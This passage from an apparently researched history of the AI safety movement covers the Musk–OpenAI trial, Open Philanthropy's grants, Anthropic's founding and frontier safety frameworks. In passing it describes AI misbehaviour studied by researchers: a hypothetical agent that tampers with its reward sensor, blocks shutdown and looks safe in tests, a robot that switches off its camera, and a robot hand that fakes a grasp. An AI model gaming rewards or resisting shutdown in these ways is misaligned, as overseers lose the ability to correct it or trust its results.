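Brockman's private journal was the most disputed exhibit at the trial. Fortune (2026) quotes a September 2017 entry in which he called the moment their only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

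Musk's lawyers presented the journal as a confession. OpenAI says Musk was demanding a commitment to the non-profit, and that Brockman and Sutskever refused because they might not keep it. Yuan (2026) reports in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman testified he had never made such a commitment to Musk. Fortune, however, reports that at the November meeting Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. According to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the judge had ruled before the trial that the journal was open to several readings, one of which supported a claim of fraud. Whichever reading is right, the entries show that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth as well as the mission in 2017, but they are weaker evidence of why he helped start a non-profit two years earlier.

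In January 2018 the founders considered raising money by selling a new digital currency. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about this. Musk rejected the idea ten days later because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, so it is hard to tell whether the safety team's concerns made any difference.

Karpathy, who had left to work for Musk's car company Tesla, then told Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google. If it kept publishing its research anyway, he wrote, it "might in fact be making things worse", since Google could copy every advance and use it on a larger scale. In the calculation above, this meant that q was close to zero and only the harms of entering the race remained. Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using the profits from self-driving cars. Musk agreed that Tesla was the only hope, but the other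 founders refused, and he left the board in February. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% without a dramatic change and told them they needed "billions per year immediately".

Altman was already designing the change. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, which kept control. The founders had first argued that an organisation free of financial obligations could best look after AGI, but within four years they needed investors to keep competing.

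### The 2018 Charter

In April 2018, between Musk's departure and the creation of the new company, OpenAI published a Charter setting out its principles and its mission, which was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Like Gubrud in 1997, OpenAI defined AGI by the work it could take over. The Charter's definition leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages. A system that could do nearly all office work but could not cook or lay bricks might meet the definition if judges counted wages in a rich country, but fail if they counted the world's workers. "Highly autonomous" also seems to exclude even a very intelligent system that only gives answers, which Karnofsky had called a tool.

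The wording was still changing. The draft that Altman sent Musk on 2 April referred to economically valuable "creative" work. Removing that word extended the definition to driving, cleaning and farming, which makes the test harder for a machine that is better at thinking than at physical work. In a 2019 post, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous" ones, which might cover some tools that the earlier wording excluded.

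OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Few companies have made such an offer to a competitor, and it was an attempt to answer the objection that OpenAI would start a race. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values, and its founders had started it because they distrusted Google, the leading candidate. Laboratories could also race for a decade and cut corners before any project came close enough to AGI for the promise to apply.

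In a contrasting clause, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This was its reason for building AI, whereas MIRI and FHI had chosen to work on theory and give advice.

Several of these ideas had appeared in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom argued that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and warned that a race would tempt developers to neglect safety. Musk and Altman had read the book, so it plausibly influenced the Charter. The source of the warning that OpenAI would publish less in future is clearer, because Sutskever had already said so in his reply about Alexander's post. No published draft or email shows who thought of the promise to stop competing, and OpenAI credited only "feedback from many people internal and external".

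OpenAI never publicly invoked the promise, though its *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited it as one of the ways the company's structure gave it the right incentives. The new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 left the promise out, according to Euronews (2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI had a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was for nobody to have the ring.

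### The verdict of May 2026

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable foundation. Witnesses included two former directors who had voted to fire Altman in 2023.

On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) explains that the jurors believed Musk had sued more than three years after learning of the conduct he complained of.

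The jurors therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise or enriched themselves at a charity's expense, or whether Musk's donations came with no conditions, as OpenAI's lawyers had argued. On the verdict form, they answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), which also reports that Musk announced an appeal. A lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* said the case did not settle how freely a non-profit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public.

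The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers had also made clear early that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. The court therefore did not consider whether a second AGI laboratory had made the world safer.

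## 2015 to 2022: Effective altruist money builds a field and helps start Anthropic

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky told donors that withholding money from the Singularity Institute would help its mission more than giving would. By 2016 he was making AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of his charity evaluator, GiveWell. He joined OpenAI's board in 2017. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from two effective altruists, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

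### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard Yudkowsky's arguments in 2007, from people who later became effective altruists. He found them interesting, but almost nobody with relevant credentials endorsed them. He explains in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he assumed at the time that any important subject has a community of qualified experts. If those experts were ignoring the Singularity Institute, he reasoned, they probably had strong objections they had not bothered to write down. His best guess was that the objections had to do with his own distinction between tools and agents.

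Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject or were afraid of looking unserious, and they reported no strong objections. In January 2014 his staff began a "shallow investigation" of AI risk, and that summer Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed with part of it, and the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky. None of the researchers whose criticisms he saw used the argument about tools and agents.

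The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 settled the matter for him. The open letter that followed was worded too broadly for him to read it as an endorsement of Bostrom, but he thought that if AI researchers had a devastating objection, the people he sent to the conference would have heard it. He concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

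The first conclusion is well supported. Machine learning researchers knew how to build AI systems, but few had studied what much more capable ones might do to the world. The second is a weaker reason to trust Bostrom and MIRI, because most people who spend years thinking about a danger believed in it before they started.

Haas had defined an epistemic community partly by its *recognised* expertise, which the futurists lacked in 2012. Karnofsky decided that he could learn little from the usual forms of recognition on this subject. Because he could direct tens of millions of dollars a year, his decision helped to create such recognition, in the form of salaries and a university research centre.

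Karnofsky expected readers to ask whether his friends had persuaded him, and called his social circle a relatively minor factor. One of his housemates was Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had argued with him about Pascal's Mugging. Beckstead had since moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, where he handled grants to MIRI.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by asking how much harm a problem does, how little other people are doing about it and how far extra effort would help. Effective altruists often write this test as a product:

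good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the percentages cancel out. If two problems are equally important and tractable, but the world spends $10 million a year on one and $1 billion on the other, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good on the first. Open Philanthropy used the criteria more loosely and did not calculate a figure for AI.

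Karnofsky used the idea of "transformative AI" to assess the importance of AI as a cause. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one depends on what the AI does to the world, so a collection of narrow systems could meet it. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published the same month, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1%.

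He expected the results to be good on the whole but saw two ways they might be catastrophic. Someone might use the technology to seize power or cause mass destruction, or the AI might pursue a badly specified goal. His example of the second was a more capable version of DeepMind's Atari player. Once a program that learns to maximize a reward signal has access to the real world, it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then stop anyone from switching the program off. It might look safe in every test, because it would find this strategy only after it was capable enough. He gave lower priority to lost jobs and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually and to attract other funders.

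On neglectedness, Karnofsky found only a few organisations devoted to the risks, most connected to effective altruism. Few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. The only other large private funder he knew of was Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

His biggest doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. He still thought transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, in which case work done in 2016 could easily be useless. He changed his mind about tractability partly because researchers had shown him technical problems they could work on immediately, such as the one about reward sensors. He also argued that grants could help even if the research did not, because they would increase the number of skilled people thinking about the problem.

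This last argument makes it hard for the programme to fail by its own standard, since a funder can always increase the number of people working on something by paying them. And because the test multiplies its factors, an estimate of tractability that is 100 times too high makes the cause look 100 times better than it is. Karnofsky admitted much of this uncertainty, calling his forecast "highly debatable" and worrying that his advisers and other effective altruists formed an "echo chamber". To guard against that, his team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, including likely critics. They spoke with 25 and met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined.

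He also thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably do more harm than good. For the time being, he wanted to reduce the risks by working with the people building it.

### What the funders did when they could not measure

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) compared how effective altruists justify spending on tropical diseases, on meat grown from animal cells and on AI safety. For AI safety, they used archives, published documents and 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, held in California and England between 2016 and 2021. They also used 15 later interviews.

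Funders could debate the numbers on tropical diseases. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, lowered its estimate of how much good deworming pills do after other researchers found errors in the underlying figures. Funders trying to prevent the end of the world could not run trials. Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, looked for other evidence about when advanced AI would arrive and found neither expert surveys nor extrapolation reliable. According to Taillandier and colleagues, the funders relied instead on "entrepreneurial intuition", an investor's feeling for which long shots are worth backing.

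Karnofsky called his approach "hits-based giving", after venture capital funds that expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest. The word "intuition" is slightly unfair to a funder that had spent two years interviewing researchers and publishing its reasons. A bigger problem with the venture capital comparison is that investors usually learn within about ten years whether a bet paid off, while someone who pays to prevent a catastrophe may never learn, since it might not have happened even without the money.

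The interviews also show why some researchers joined the field and others stayed away. A computer science graduate student had rejected the arguments about AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but changed his mind after thinking about the moral value of future people. A professor said that working on the subject would mean losing his funding and supporting fewer students. Open Philanthropy's money could solve the professor's problem but not resolve the student's original doubts.

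Not everyone in the movement liked the new priority. A researcher at Open Philanthropy said that the leaders' interest in existential risk might feel "out of touch" to other members. A fellow at FHI hoped that it was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Another FHI researcher described effective altruism's ambition to shape the far future as "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". The interviewees were not a random sample, so these remarks don't show how common each view was. The last remark also describes Bostrom's institute better than it describes Karnofsky's 2016 case, which depended on a possible disaster within 20 years. A reader who cared only about people already alive, and did not want a posthuman future, could have accepted Karnofsky's case.

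### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to the risks of advanced AI by October 2022, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*. Campos and Schiff give a total of $330 million by 2023. Open Philanthropy's undated web page *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists more than 240 grants worth over $370 million. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its *Navigating Transformative AI* reports more than 480 grants.

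The table lists some of the period's main grants, mostly from the funder's own records. The information on the first grant comes from the Longterm Wiki database entry *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads at the University of California, Berkeley. BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, is a separate non-profit that hires staff and buys equipment for CHAI.

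| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million |
| August 2016 | CHAI, to open the centre | $5,555,550 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 |
| November 2019 | CHAI, for student and postdoctoral research | $200,000 |
| November 2019 | BERI, for work with CHAI | $705,000 |
| 2021 | CHAI, renewal | $11,955,246 |
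| February 2022 | BERI, for CHAI's computers | $1,126,160 |
| 2022 or later | BERI, for CHAI's interns | $500,000 |

These records contradict the claim in Taillandier and colleagues' study that CHAI received $211 million between 2016 and 2023. Open Philanthropy's launch grant, the small 2019 grant recorded in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and the renewal add up to about $17.7 million. The 2019 and 2022 grants to BERI, together with the one recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships*, bring the total to about $20 million. Two earlier grants to BERI would add a little more. The study's figure is most likely $21.1 million with the decimal point left out.

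The error changes which organisation appears to have received the most money. According to the study, Open Philanthropy spent a little over $270 million on AI safety research in those years. If $211 million had gone to CHAI, a single university centre would have received more than three-quarters of the total. Taillandier and colleagues list two other recipients, OpenAI with $30 million and MIRI with $14 million. With the corrected figure, OpenAI, a company-like laboratory that was trying to build AGI, received the most of the three.

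Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI, despite Karnofsky's earlier criticism. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, more than twice what Thiel had given the institute in a decade. Karnofsky thought MIRI's management had improved a good deal since 2012.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Karnofsky's organisation responded with a larger proposal, under which it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend on anything, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership and that the research itself was a secondary benefit.

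Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the organisations at the forefront of AI research would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It could find only two organisations that were clearly at the forefront, OpenAI and DeepMind. It also argued that a funder with a board seat could press for safety research, learn how the field worked and help make safety a respectable subject among AI researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit the office about once a week.

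Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It wrote on the same page that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. These ties do not show that the grant was a favour, and anyone choosing among AI laboratories in 2017 would have put OpenAI near the top. That August, Open Philanthropy generally stopped including such disclosures in its public accounts of grants and removed most of the old ones, so outsiders can't easily check how unusual this case was.

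Critics in the safety community later argued that the grant had helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Campos and Schiff attribute the main defence to Moskovitz, whose money funded the grant. He argued that OpenAI would have survived without it, because either OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or its other donors would have given more.

In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic compares AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. OpenAI says it received roughly $135 million in total donations. With that amount, the chance of producing at least one such model is 1 − 0.99^135, or 74%. Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, it is 1 − 0.99^105, or 65%. In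 this toy model, the grant raises the chance by nine percentage points, and it would add less if OpenAI had other funding available.

The defender in the same discussion thought the urn was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and some smaller results along the way. He added that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the $1 billion its founders had announced. This last point is weak, because most of that money never arrived and Musk threatened to stop paying six months after the grant. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was probably more useful to OpenAI than either side assumed, though OpenAI's researchers were good enough that other investors might have provided the money instead.

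The board seat's effect is even harder to establish. The defender wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns", and that one can rarely prove what a single director changed. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but its defenders have not named a specific decision that changed. Karnofsky's seat did not stop OpenAI from creating its for-profit company during the term of the grant. The plan had reportedly annoyed him in 2017, but he may have accepted it by the time the company was created.

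### From MIRI's circle to the laboratories

Campos and Schiff see 2015 and 2016 as the years when power in the field moved from the circle around MIRI to people more comfortable in industry, and they name Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano. The newcomers thought making AI safe was difficult but far from hopeless. They also expected AI to improve gradually, which would let researchers learn from each generation of systems before the next arrived. If that is right, safety researchers should work where the best systems are. But if AI is likely to leap from harmless to unstoppable, as Yudkowsky feared, experiments on today's systems may teach researchers little about a later, dangerous one.

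The change was partly in method. MIRI had concentrated on theorems about idealised reasoners. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues, set out problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems. Amodei and Christiano had both been at the dinner that led to OpenAI, and each led its safety team for a time.

Some of the field's new leaders had been unconvinced by its earlier ones. Karnofsky and Amodei both challenged the Singularity Institute's ideas in their 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn. Ten years later, Amodei co-founded Anthropic and Tallinn led its first investment round.

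Campos and Schiff exaggerate one cause of the shift by treating the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI as money its donors gave. Their broad account still holds up, because the real donations were large compared with MIRI's income and Open Philanthropy supported both sides. MIRI kept its funding, but it was no longer the obvious place to go for someone who worried about AI.

### Anthropic's founders and first investors

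Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. They wanted to train large AI models themselves and do safety research on them. Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money."

In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz took part, as did Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had no comparable history with effective altruism. In April 2022 the company raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to press reports, his companies supplied about $500 million of it.

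Bankman-Fried described himself as "earning to give", which means getting rich to donate the money. He told an interviewer that there were "trillions of people who have not yet been born", and his charitable foundation set up the FTX Future Fund in 2022 to protect their interests. According to MIT Technology Review, the fund had made 262 grants and investments by June, including one to a Cornell academic who worked on AI alignment. Bankman-Fried also spent $11 million on campaigning for a former FHI researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon and lost.

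This worried people who already thought the field depended on too few donors. Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, told MIT Technology Review that a handful of funders with "a very particular ideology" favoured ideas that matched their own, and that researchers had to speak the same language to get money. Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of existing AI systems, found it "very strange" that anyone trying to do the most good would end up working on AGI. Kemp's criticism is harder for the funders to dismiss because he works on existential risk himself.

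FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. Grantees lost money they had been counting on. Anthropic had already received the investment, and the administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. Amodei has since said he saw enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares.

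Effective altruists and their allies therefore supplied most of the money Anthropic raised in its first two years. This is stronger evidence of influence than the OpenAI grant, but other investors would probably have backed Anthropic without them, because its founders had helped build GPT-3, the most impressive language model of 2020, and Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI. Those investors might have wanted a product sooner, and a founder with no idea how to make money would have found it harder to refuse.

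### The argument over working at the frontier

Anthropic's founders, like OpenAI's, assumed that others would build powerful AI anyway. They argued that safety researchers needed access to the most capable models because some dangers might appear only in those models. They also argued that a company that lagged behind would have little influence on its competitors or governments. Amodei also hoped for what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its precautions.

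The safety community was divided over OpenAI and Anthropic. Campos and Schiff describe one camp that thinks the two companies take the risks of AI much more seriously than a company like Meta. The other camp holds OpenAI and Anthropic chiefly responsible for speeding up AI and doubts that their safety research makes up for it.

To settle their disagreement, the two camps would have to estimate the fraction c by which competition from a new laboratory raises the overall risk of disaster, and the fraction s by which the laboratory's safety research and example lower it. The new risk is the old one multiplied by (1 + c)(1 − s), so the laboratory helps only if s is greater than c/(1 + c). If competition makes disaster 25% more likely, the research and example have to remove more than 20% of the resulting risk. Nobody has measured either number. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental campaigners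 can count species or measure carbon dioxide, whereas people in this field have to guess how a company will behave and what its leaders really intend.

The founders could reply that c is small in their case, because they were already building frontier models at OpenAI and the right comparison is with their having stayed there. That is fair about their own labour, but a second company also raises its own money, hires its own researchers and gives the first company a competitor to race against. They also had an alternative, as Christiano's choice shows. He left OpenAI around the same time to start the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that did theoretical research and later set up a group to test the companies' models.

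Some people in the field came to doubt their own role. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes because its staff could no longer tell whether they had reduced the danger from AI or helped speed up its development.

### What Anthropic's leaders say about effective altruism

In 2025 *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" on it, did not identify with the term and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, said she had met effective altruists there but that "it's not a theme of the organization".

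burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, replied with a list of connections. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. He had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, and in January 2025 he joined the company. Askell's former husband, William MacAskill, is one of the founders of effective altruism. The author of the post is anonymous, but most of these facts are easy to check.

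The post accepts that Daniela Amodei need not call herself an effective altruist, but objects to the suggestion that Anthropic has little to do with the movement. She has also compared the relationship to sharing some of a political ideology's ideas without belonging to a party. This comparison is more accurate than her first answer, but it still omits the effective altruist money that helped start the company.

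FTX is an obvious reason for the distance, since after 2022 many people knew effective altruism mainly as Bankman-Fried's philosophy. A commenter on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* compares calling yourself an effective altruist to telling someone you are a Christian when the only Christians they have heard of are Mormons. A company that sells to large businesses also has commercial reasons to avoid the label.

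The movement's more tangible connection to Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. In March 2025 it had three members, according to burner2. One ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, another had been a managing director at GiveWell, and the third led a charity that GiveWell had funded for years.

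## 2016 to 2026: Which risks gained a hearing in companies and research

By 2016, people who worried about superintelligence could get jobs at companies trying to build it. They needed help from machine learning researchers, many of whom regarded the subject as science fiction, so they had to describe the danger as something researchers could test on existing systems.

### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

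Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues did this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Three of the six worked at Google and one at OpenAI. They wanted to know how machine learning systems cause accidents, and they described five problems:

1. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect).
2. It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera (reward hacking).
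3. It cannot ask about every object it finds, so it has to learn from a few answers that sweet wrappers are rubbish and phones are not (scalable oversight).
4. It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
5. It learns its habits in an office and then goes to work in a factory, where some of them are dangerous (distributional shift).

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect three of these problems to the futurists. They link side effects to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns everything into paperclips because it has no other goal. They link reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive AI, and scalable oversight to the question of how people could supervise a superintelligence. These links are plausible given who wrote the paper that listed the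 problems. But reward hacking was also a common problem in reinforcement learning, and statisticians and robotics engineers already worried about the last two problems on the list.

Amodei and his colleagues kept the old fear that a machine may do what its designers asked for instead of what they wanted, but dropped the scenarios of sudden takeoff and extinction. They wrote that extreme scenarios about superintelligence tended to make the discussion of accidents speculative, and that people could discuss accidents productively without them. They also treated fairness, privacy and deliberate misuse as related subjects that other people were studying. That was a sensible way to limit a paper, but many researchers still draw the boundary between safety and ethics in roughly the same place.

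Companies took up scalable oversight with particular enthusiasm, because it turned out to improve their products. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and DeepMind's Shane Legg were among the authors of a joint study by OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which one looked more like a backflip. A neural network then learned to give each clip a score, R, so that

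chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

By this formula, a clip that scores one point more than another should win about 73% of the time. The robot practised to raise its score and learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written down what a backflip was. Reward hacking still occurred in another test, where a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only looked as if it had succeeded.

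OpenAI later used this method on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, and that November it released ChatGPT. A technique from safety research was now helping the company make money. The companies' goal was narrower than Yudkowsky's. He had wanted an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, whereas the companies trained their models on what hired raters preferred. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, object that this treats a person as "a training signal" and does not study how AI affects them.

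### Catastrophe returns in the safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In these frameworks, a company names dangerous capabilities, tests its new models for them and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has one. For example, if a model could substantially help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect the model from theft and block requests for that help before releasing it.

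This idea came largely from the safety network. Anthropic credited it to the group that tested models at Christiano's Alignment Research Center and later became the separate organisation METR. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. Few other ideas from the network have a known author, a documented path into a company and a company decision that depended on them.

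*Whose Safety?*, a 2026 study by Silva and Serena Oduro, finds that the frameworks converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Futurists had long feared loss of control. The other two dangers mostly concern people who misuse AI. *Concrete Problems* had left misuse to others, though Bostrom had written in 2002 about the misuse of powerful technology. The frameworks list capabilities that a company can test for, whereas the futurists had argued about superintelligence in general.

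Most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. A company could find that its model disadvantages Black applicants for housing or jobs, and such a framework would not require it to act. Silva names two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use. OpenAI's first framework tracked how well its models could persuade people, but the company removed that category in April 2025 and said it would address the risk through other policies.

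Companies can still test for bias outside these frameworks, and they have to obey discrimination laws. But a company uses its framework to say which dangers would make it hold back a model. In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such a framework.

### What safety researchers publish

Silva's main study covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified 2,182 of them as safety papers based on their titles and abstracts, using a narrow definition of safety drawn from the companies' frameworks. Almost three-quarters of these were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 were mainly about controlling AIs, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

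Silva concludes that the catastrophes people cite in public to justify the field hardly appear in its published research. The count is too narrow to fully support that conclusion. Each paper got only one main topic, and a researcher who studies a model's internals may hope to catch a deceptive AI without saying so in the abstract. Companies and non-profits also publish much of their work on these subjects outside conferences.

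An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), covered a much broader range of work. It drew on a search for papers up to November 2023 with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI that resists correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends ordinary safety engineering, and they warn that tying it to extinction puts off researchers who do not believe in that danger. Their warning is fair, but a search for "robust" also finds work by many engineers who never thought of themselves as part of AI safety, so the review cannot show how much the futurists influenced those who did.

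The two fields also differ in what they accept as evidence. In Silva's data, about 1% of safety papers included studies of people, compared with more than 10% of ethics papers. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, and found that those with technical backgrounds tended to value human studies less. Bo's team recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so the divide may be wider elsewhere. Researchers can measure some risks by running a model on a benchmark, which gives those risks an advantage over ones that take months of interviews to study.

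### How the community reproduces itself

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how people come to work on AI safety. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had known effective altruists as a close-knit group on the edge of academia. In Overthink's *Episode 101*, she explains that the team began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving heavily to effective altruist causes, by looking at whom his FTX Future Fund supported. Their study, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, argues that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the study examined four sites: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

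The career website 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, sorts vacancies by the problem they address. It has presented jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce existential risk. Once people are in the field, they share a good deal of research on the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, as *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that working on alignment for a living is not enough to join the forum. Applicants have to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both Transformer and much of the field it criticises here.)

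Forecasts of when AGI will arrive give members a reason to hurry, and the habit of forecasting has spread to politicians. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked people around the room at one of his AI forums for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Researchers in the community post papers without waiting for peer review and quickly build on one another's work. Prizes bring in outsiders and signal which questions matter. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its views on the future of AI.

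Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community will keep its influence because its members work throughout companies, universities and policy organisations. FTX's collapse partly tested this claim, and Ahmed told Hendrix that by 2024 the community was "bigger than ever". Ahmed also complained that the community lacked a culture of disclosure, and she had seen people on forums advise one another to leave out their links to effective altruism. But she found most of the people she interviewed earnest, and some did not consider themselves effective altruists.

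The study is good evidence of how someone can go from a student reading group to a job at an AI company without leaving the same social world, but weaker evidence that its members think alike. A team that starts from one donor's grants will find people who have something in common with that donor. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. Ahmed and colleagues also used a looser definition than Haas, one that did not require recognised expertise. They did not compare companies that hired from the community with companies that did not, so they cannot say which corporate decisions the community changed.

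### What maps of co-authors can prove

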